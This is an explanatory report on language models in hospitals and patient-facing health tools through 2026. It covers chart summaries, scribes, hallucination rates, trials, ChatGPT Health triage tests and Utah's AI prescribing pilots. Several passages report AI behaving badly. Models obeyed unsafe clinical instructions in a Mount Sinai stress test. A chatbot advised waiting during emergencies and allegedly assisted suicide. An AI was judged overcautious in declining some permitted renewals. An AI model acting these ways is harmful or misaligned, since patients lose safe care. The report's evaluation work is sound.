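Hospitals that lack the staff to test a sepsis model now also have language models to test, many of which came with software the hospitals already owned. By the end of 2025, about half of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the United States were using generative AI built into their electronic health record, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026). By June 2026, clinicians were calling up Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as the previous November. Idem Labs wants outside evaluation of such tools and takes its figures from other sources, but this rapid growth is consistent with the American Medical Association's surveys of doctors.

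### What the software does

Clinicians mostly use language models in four ways:

- Note-writing software, often called an ambient scribe, records a visit, turns the speech into text and drafts the note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it.
- Summary tools condense a patient's record before an appointment, at a change of shift or at discharge.
- Question-answering tools search medical literature, drug labels or the patient's own record and reply in ordinary language.
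- Diagnostic advisers suggest diagnoses and treatments, or check a doctor's plan for mistakes.

Language models that advise on diagnosis are the most similar to MYCIN and Watson, but only 17% of doctors in the 2026 survey used AI to help with diagnosis. The other uses look more like clerical work, but a note that wrongly records a drug allergy can mislead every doctor who reads it later.

A patient with a long illness may have more notes than software can read at once, so summarising the record is partly a matter of choosing which notes to include. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early version of Epic's tool at UC San Diego Health. The software sent some of the patient's notes, such as discharge summaries and notes from emergency and clinic doctors, to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a fixed instruction. The notes and the summary together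 had to fit into 8,192 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), or roughly 6,000 English words. A fact that appeared only in an omitted note couldn't reach the summary, however good the model was.

### ChatGPT and Epic's records

In September 2026 OpenAI began letting hospitals connect their Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product it had announced in January. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) gives examples of questions a clinician might ask, such as what has changed since a patient's last visit. ChatGPT's answers cite the parts of the record that support them. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that the connection is read-only. ChatGPT also can't place orders or message patients, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic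 plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* says clinicians are responsible for reviewing the underlying record.

Seven organisations signed up as launch partners, including Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose doctors trained Watson for Oncology. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Epic pointed out on X that OpenAI had built the connection using freely available interfaces. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that Epic has tested the product.

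UCSF Health in San Francisco, the pilot partner, was still working with frontline staff to "validate these capabilities in practice", its chief executive said in the announcement. OpenAI was already inviting other customers to turn on the link.

Hospital technology leaders generally want more than a vendor's word before they do that. Cedars-Sinai, another launch partner, reviews AI products for security, accuracy and the rate of invented content. It also tests for bias on its own data and asks what safeguards exist if a model's performance drifts. Executives on two panels at a 2026 industry meeting emphasized governance, clean data, cybersecurity and trust, according to Lubell in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails*. Some hospitals are deliberately moving slowly. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features and planned to introduce them gradually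 with clinical oversight, according to Diaz (2026) in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*.

### Exam scores and safety tests

Medical exams soon stopped being much use for testing language models. By late 2023, Microsoft researchers had gotten GPT-4 to correctly answer about 90% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, which left little room for later models to show improvement.

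OpenAI tested the Epic link by asking physicians to grade ChatGPT's answers on 27 clinical tasks. Of their 4,363 ratings, 99.1% judged the response safe. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the lowest figure was 97.9%, for reviews of a patient's medication history. The test is closer to real work than an exam is, but OpenAI ran it, and a safe answer can still leave out something the doctor needed to know. If a tool used 16 million times a month were unsafe 0.9% of the time, it would also give about 144,000 unsafe answers in that month.

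Outside researchers have been less impressed. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. All 16 language models tested did worse on it than on ordinary tests of medical knowledge. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and outscored the four models they were compared with.

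The models did worst on race. The researchers gave each model several versions of the same case, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity, and asked it to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. The test was strict, because a model passed only if its prediction did not change at all. The average score was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. Even so, this kind of fault can harm patients. Hospitals that used past costs to measure need underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

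Another 2026 experiment measured whether models obey unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that a team led by Mount Sinai in New York gave 601 cases to 20 open-weight models, whose parameters others can use. Most of the cases were synthetic, and 100 came from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. For each case, the model had to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. Sometimes the researchers added a short reminder that encouraged the model to verify any request that conflicted with safety or refer it to someone else.

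The reminders were only a few sentences long, but they cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of the sets of ten. Some of the other sets included both safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tries a question once and gets a good answer has only weak evidence that the next answer will be safe.

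None of this measures risk in a working hospital, as the paper states. The cases were multiple-choice and designed to test obedience to bad instructions, which may be rare in practice. MedGuard's researchers also tried adding safety instructions and got only limited and inconsistent improvements. The two results can both be right, because a reminder to verify a suspicious order addresses the specific mistake tested in the Mount Sinai cases, while a general instruction to be safe doesn't specify how a model should handle a patient's race.

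### Invented details in notes and summaries

Language models sometimes write things that have no basis in the source, which researchers call hallucination. Published rates range from under 2% to over 40%, partly because researchers count different things. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check notes sentence by sentence. Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, judged each summary as a whole. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, in a 2026 preprint summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), broke summaries into single facts.

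| Evaluation | What the model wrote | What the researchers counted | Share with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical notes | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Emergency visit summaries, by GPT-4 | Whole summaries | 42% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Record summaries, by a tool in Epic | Single facts | 11.79% |

The gap between the first two rows is smaller than it looks. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention, and these errors occur independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes will have at least one. Most of the study's researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops note-writing software, so its figures do not come from an independent group. Even so, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the invented sentences were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left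 uncorrected. The models omitted information more often than they invented it, with an omission rate of 3.45%.

Kornblith's team also found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries, and only a third of the summaries had no errors. Most errors were minor. The errors averaged 0.57 on a 0-to-7 scale of potential harm, and only three scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher. GPT-4 is now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would summarize the same visits.

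In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues studied 706 summaries that Epic's tool produced in actual use, covering 445 encounters in a seven-hospital health system. Checking every fact by hand would have taken too long, so they built a program to find invented details. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 facts. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 facts, or about 60 each. The program flagged about seven facts per summary.

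Yesil Science concludes that the AI fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. That is a little too confident, because the detector of fabrications was validated on only five summaries. If all the detector's disagreements with physicians were false alarms, the true rate would be closer to 9%, which would still be far too high for a document that a doctor might read instead of the notes.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes are often repetitive, so this may be less serious than it sounds, and the figure doesn't measure how many important facts were missing. The tool's inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of repeated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

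Nearly all the clinicians surveyed (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. Given the error rate, it is worrying that almost half were comfortable doing so, though Yesil Science interprets the figure as a sign of scepticism.

Note-writing software has similar faults. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in outpatient clinics, where 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those staff saw it often. One doctor wrote that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". The survey recorded only what staff noticed, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

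Doctors also make mistakes in their paperwork, so a fair test has to count those. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians at UCSF compared summaries written by doctors and by a model for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equal in overall quality. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete, and averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the doctors' summaries.

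A doctor is supposed to catch these errors before signing. NYU Langone tested this step on 100 admissions, using a tool inside Epic. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the summaries written by physicians, but the senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI ones (Becker's Hospital Review, *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*). Automation bias is a likely reason, since a tired resident has little cause to look closely at a polished draft. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a similar failure in emergency care, where doctors missed AI errors before the summaries reached patients.

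### From pilot to routine use

Yuksel and colleagues (2025) describe the hospital-wide launch of an assistant they built into Epic at a Belgian university hospital. They ran it on the hospital's own computers to protect patients' privacy. Before answering, the software searches the patient's record, the hospital's documents and medical literature, then passes the relevant passages to Qwen3, an open-weight model.

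In the team's one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. The team then released it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. The average fell from about 17 conversations per person per month to about three, though more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, and Yuksel and colleagues describe use as sustained. Doctors who join a pilot are probably keener than their colleagues, so a hospital that multiplies its pilot results by the size of its staff will overestimate use.

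Impressions of time saved can be just as misleading. In a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025, Stanford emailed AI-written discharge summaries every morning to 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit, who were free to ignore them (Stanford University, 2026). More than 65% of the doctors thought the summaries saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes each. TechTarget reports that the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

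The researchers suggested that the real benefit was less mental effort. That may be true for some doctors, since starting from a draft can be easier than starting from nothing, even if it takes as long. However, three of the ten survey respondents reported a higher mental load, and two had higher burnout scores. Ten respondents are too few to support firm conclusions from either result.

### Trials with working clinicians

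Randomised trials of note-writing software have found modest time savings. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two products or to neither. Doctors assigned Nabla spent about 10% less time on their notes than the control group. Doctors assigned Microsoft's product were not significantly faster. They used the software in only about a third of their visits, so regular users may have gained more. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports another trial, in which doctors soon began ignoring a generative AI assistant.

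Doctors don't automatically diagnose more accurately when they use an accurate model. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors a set of written cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Many of the doctors had never learned to use such a tool well, and they often stuck to their first idea. As in the tests of MYCIN, someone had already examined the patients and written up the findings, so the result doesn't mean the doctors should have left the diagnosis to GPT-4.

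The most encouraging evidence is from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, runs in the background during a visit. At set points, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reads the clinician's notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a probable mistake. The clinician still makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the software over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software.

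This was a large comparison in ordinary care, which Watson for Oncology never had. AI Consult also avoids the "Greek Oracle" design that Miller and Masarie criticised. But OpenAI helped to run the study, and the reviewers judged care from the written notes, so clinicians may look more careful just because the software prompts them to write fuller notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better. Penda also worked hard to get its clinicians to use the software, and a hospital that only switches on a similar feature may see much less benefit.

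### Old faults in new software

Companies now less often present a good test score as proof of benefit in their sales material. OpenAI says that its physician ratings measure how ChatGPT works with health information, and it doesn't claim that patients live longer. IBM promised much more on less evidence. Buyers may still mistake a figure like 99.1% safe for a measure of what happens to patients.

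Vendors still sell these tools before outsiders have tested them. Clinicians were already using Epic's summaries millions of times a month when Bodanki and colleagues posted their findings. OpenAI launched the Epic link while a pilot was still under way, citing its own figures. The wider literature does not yet make up for the lack of outside testing. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of work on invented content, included 21 sources, only five of which were studies that tested anything.

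AI features that come with the health record and are on by default are a new obstacle to local validation. Idem Labs estimates that they make up 70% to 80% of AI deployments. When a hospital buys a separate product, somebody must decide at least once whether it is good enough. A default feature may go into use without that decision or a committee meeting, unless the hospital holds features back, as Memorial Health did. *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren't sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that clinical leaders at several large health systems think AI spending is outpacing strategic discipline.

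Local testing is worthwhile, as a group of hospitals in Taiwan found while building a tool to help nurses write handover notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, in testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. The developers tightened its instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They decided to display vital signs directly from the record instead, and kept the model for summarising written reports, where it seemed more reliable.

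Monitoring after launch is uneven. In Belgium, users gave less feedback once the assistant became routine, which is easily mistaken for satisfaction. Yuksel and colleagues concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring as well. Duke University's health system does better with a tool that summarises patients' social needs, such as housing or transport, when they leave hospital. DIHI (2026), the Duke institute that built the tool, reports that it had written notes for 13,491 hospital stays by mid-2026, and that clinicians had graded its quality for six months after launch, with averages above 4.75 out of 5. The institute is evaluating its own product, but it has continued to monitor it since launch. It estimates that the tool saves 975 hours of staff time a year, which works out at two or three minutes per patient.

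### Are language models a different case?

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* argues that language models repeat the failures of earlier clinical software. These include misplaced trust in vendors' assurances, users who know too little about sophisticated systems, and weak governance. It also argues that the risk is in some ways greater now, because a language model's mistakes read as fluently as an expert's writing. The NYU results support that point. A nurse can recognize a sepsis score of 7 as a computer's estimate more easily than a neat paragraph about a patient's history, which looks like something a colleague wrote.

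Language models have much broader abilities than INTERNIST-1 or Watson, and a doctor can ask them a follow-up question or ask for the same facts in another form. But a hospital has to test each use separately, because performance can vary by task. The Taiwanese tool was good at reports and bad at temperatures, and OpenAI's safety ratings differed among its 27 tasks. A general tool therefore takes more work to evaluate than a narrow one.

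Language models also need little data entry, unlike the old diagnostic programs. This helps explain why doctors use them, but it isn't evidence that they work. Mammography software and Epic's sepsis model needed no typing, and both spread before anyone had shown a benefit.

Many doctors have chosen to use AI, unlike the nurses who had a sepsis alert added to their screens. Doctors who pick a tool and keep using it probably benefit from it, though the Stanford pilot shows that they can misjudge how much. That inference is weaker for tools that are switched on by default. In the survey by Bodanki and colleagues, only 46.1% of clinicians said they used Epic's summaries often, although the tool was available in the record.

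The trials are the strongest reason to think language models differ from earlier clinical AI. Mammography software got its first large test in ordinary American clinics nine years after FDA approval, while Penda's results came less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Note-writing software has also been through randomised trials while it is still new. But these trials measured errors and time, and their good results apply only to the products and tasks tested. A 10% reduction in time spent on notes in Los Angeles, for example, is not evidence that a chart summary in another hospital is accurate.

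Some product designs also make checking easier. Gao and colleagues explain that Duke's Scout, a search tool for patient records, attaches a citation to each claim so that the clinician can look up the original entry. Checking a patient's own blood test is much easier than checking the articles Watson cited. But clinicians can't tell from the citations what the summary left out, and the citations help only those who click on them.

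Language models improve quickly, so both favourable and unfavourable studies of them go out of date. Defenders can fairly make this objection to a study of GPT-4, because newer models are almost certainly better on average. iCAD made the same objection about mammography software in 2007, and the newer versions turned out to add little, though the improvement in language models is much better established. Among the favourable studies, UC San Diego evaluated the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and Penda's clinicians used GPT-4o. An update can make a model better at most tasks and worse at one, and a hospital relying on last year's evaluation won't know which task got worse.

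A hospital could rerun old cases, as the MYCIN team routinely did. After each update to the tool, it could run a few dozen of its own records through it, several times each because the answers vary. Bodanki's detector suggests that software could do much of the checking, once clinicians have tested the detector on far more than five summaries.

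## Language models that advise patients directly, 2018 to 2026

A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache usually cannot check the answer, whereas a doctor can check an AI summary against the patient's record. Companies were selling medical advice by software to the public several years before ChatGPT. The best known was the British company Babylon Health.

### Babylon Health

Babylon's symptom checker asked patients about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and how urgently to seek care. It estimated the probability of diseases from the answers and did not use a language model, so its method was closer to that of de Dombal's abdominal-pain program than to ChatGPT's.

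In the summer of 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on publicly available questions from the exam for British general practitioners. According to Telecare Aware, the software scored 80% in a separate test on 100 sets of symptoms, which seven primary care doctors also took. The company's paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), reported that the software was about as accurate as doctors and that its triage advice (how urgently to seek care) was on average safer than theirs. As in the third MYCIN study, the judge didn't know which answers came from the software.

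Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) disputed Babylon's claims about its AI in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to The Lancet. They found no "convincing evidence" that the software could do better than doctors and said it might do significantly worse, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018). They also commended Babylon for describing its system and tests in fair detail, Management in Practice reports. Coiera had also criticised the 93% agreement figure for Watson.

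The exam score was the weakest part of Babylon's case, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and a patient may not. The comparison with doctors was stronger evidence, but it also used written cases and included only seven doctors, so the results depended heavily on who they were.

Babylon expanded anyway, and by its own count people in England, the European Union, Canada, Southeast Asia and Saudi Arabia had used the checker more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. Babylon also won a contract to develop a digital health service for Wolverhampton, a city of 300,000. The local hospital trust ended the contract in 2022, eight years early, when only 5,000 people had registered, according to LSE.

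Investors valued Babylon at $4.2 billion when it went public in 2021. HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023) reports that it went bankrupt in 2023 and sold its British telemedicine service for about $620,000. The collapse is weak evidence about the quality of the symptom checker, since the company owed its main lender $380.5 million and had run short of cash. Babylon overreached by offering the checker to the public on such thin evidence.

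### What chatbots offer the public

Far more people now ask chatbots about their health than ever used Babylon, though the figures are rough. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million American adults a day. That seems high, because a survey published in 2024 found that one in six American adults, or a little over 40 million people, asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month. OpenAI's figure may include users in other countries.

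OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate product for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records to it and ask about their care, according to Medical Economics. OpenAI says the product "isn’t intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But someone who asks it whether a pain can wait until Monday will probably act on the answer.

### The Oxford experiment

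In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

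Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between.

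| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of identifying one. Each group chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases.

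Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. Participants supplied more of these details later in only seven of the 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Berner's 1994 comparison had raised the same worry about doctors who used diagnostic programs.

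Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions or with a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both and found that neither predicted how well real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did.

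The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. A person with a real headache has more reason to pay attention and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and the scenarios described common conditions that many people would recognise.

The models tested are also much less capable than current ones, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Better medical knowledge alone would make little difference, because GPT-4o on its own already named a relevant condition almost 95% of the time. A newer model would have to be better at drawing out symptoms and at making its main advice hard to miss. Newer models may well be better at both, but this can't be judged from an exam score.

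### Tests of emergency advice

Seven weeks after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which they described as the first independent evaluation of the product. They presented 60 clinician-written cases in 16 versions each and compared the advice in the 960 responses with the level of urgency that three physicians had assigned.

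ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but did worse when the danger was less obvious. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In some of these answers, it mentioned the warning signs in its explanation and still advised waiting.

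Both kinds of error matter. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people asking about their symptoms, 10 have an emergency and 700 have nothing urgent. At the rates in the test, the chatbot would tell about five of the 10 people with emergencies to wait and would send about 455 of the 700 with nothing urgent to a doctor sooner than necessary.

The real rates could be quite different. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, and emergencies were one of four urgency levels, so a few difficult scenarios could account for much of the 52%. The study also didn't test a telephone nurse or an internet search on the same cases. Still, the researchers supplied the facts, so the errors can't be due to patients forgetting to mention a symptom. In the Oxford experiment, too, the models on their own were much better at naming a condition than at judging what to do about it.

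OpenAI's statement that the product isn't for diagnosis or treatment is only a partial answer, because it doesn't cover advice on how soon to see a doctor. Gizmodo notes that ChatGPT Health is designed to direct users to professional help in high-risk cases, but in the test it did so unreliably. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the chatbot also underestimated mental health crises.

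OpenAI may have improved the product since the test, which was published in February 2026. Outsiders would have to rerun the cases to find out.

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. Families have sued separately over the deaths of relatives.

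OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It had earlier responded to the families' complaints by adding parental controls and break reminders. None of this directly addresses the allegation about medical advice. The suits don't establish how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, since even a very low rate would produce many cases among so many users.

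### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Companies in Utah are testing AI that makes medical decisions itself, whereas chatbots give advice that users can ignore. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision.

The office's agreement with the company Doctronic took effect in October 2025. Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Before each renewal it must ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

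Under the original plan, a physician would approve each of the first 250 renewals before it went to a pharmacy and review the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After that, physicians would check only a random sample.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the state had not consulted them before the launch, and warned that patients who renew without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first phase,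 but the board was mainly concerned about what would follow. Public Citizen made a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), that physicians' review would become occasional.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. Like the 93% agreement reported for Watson in Bangalore, the 97% is biased upward because only the disagreements got a second review.

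The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about an important symptom, they might miss that symptom too. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals, but this could also let more unsuitable ones through.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months after launch. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

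Utah has since tightened some of the terms. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state later began an independent evaluation and changed the rule for leaving the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs before that group can advance.

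### The acne pilot and the problem of rare harms

In October 2026 Utah went further and let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions. An adult with mild or moderate acne uploads photographs of their face and answers questions in an app. The AI chooses a cream or gel from a set of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

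ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In the next stage, up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample each week.

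The state describes the requirements slightly differently. Two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the last stage requires monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

The company Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. This concordance figure doesn't show whether patients' skin improves or how serious the remaining cases are.

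Observing 500 patients is enough to reveal a common harm but can miss a rare one. If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.6%, or six in every 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 500 patients is about 5%. Seeing none is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. With no cases among the first 100 patients, the same 5% threshold gives a limit of about 3%.

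| True rate of harm | Chance of at least one case in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |

These figures depend on somebody noticing the harm. A physician who reviews a prescription sees the AI's decision but not what happens to the patient afterwards. Once physicians check only a tenth of prescriptions, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would come up for review on average once in 10,000. Patients could report a serious harm much sooner, and the company must tell the state about any severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then loses its autonomy and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

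This level of caution is probably reasonable for acne creams, since serious harm is unlikely and most mistakes are reversible. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Utah seems to recognise this and has removed the heart drug flecainide from Doctronic's list. But Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, possibly including diabetes injections, and a good record with blood pressure pills would be little evidence that those renewals are safe.

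Utah's contracts also put more responsibility on the company than a chatbot's disclaimer does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. But the state can't waive federal law, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke has asked whether the software needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

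The pilots move software from advising to deciding, but unlike Babylon, they do it openly and in stages. Whether they become overreach depends on the last stage. By then the state will know how often physicians agreed with the AI, and it should also find out how patients fared.

### People without a doctor

The best argument for these products is that many people can't easily see a doctor. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic cites a survey in which new patients in large American cities waited an average of about 26 days for an appointment. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the Mount Sinai test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real".

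For someone with no doctor, a chatbot is fairly compared with what they would otherwise do, such as search the internet or wait. Even an imperfect chatbot could be better. The Oxford experiment made roughly this comparison, and the chatbots did not help. That result may not hold for current models, but a company that cites poor access to care as a reason to use its chatbot should have to show that the chatbot does better than a search engine.

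The case for automatic renewals is stronger, because the patient already has a diagnosis and a treatment that a clinician chose. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may go without. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if those figures are right, they don't measure how much of the problem the AI solves. Utah could measure that by offering AI renewals to a random half of the patients who apply and counting how many in each half run out of medicine.

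Chatbots also have safer uses than judging emergencies. The American Academy of Family Physicians mentions summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment, though these mostly help people who already have a doctor.
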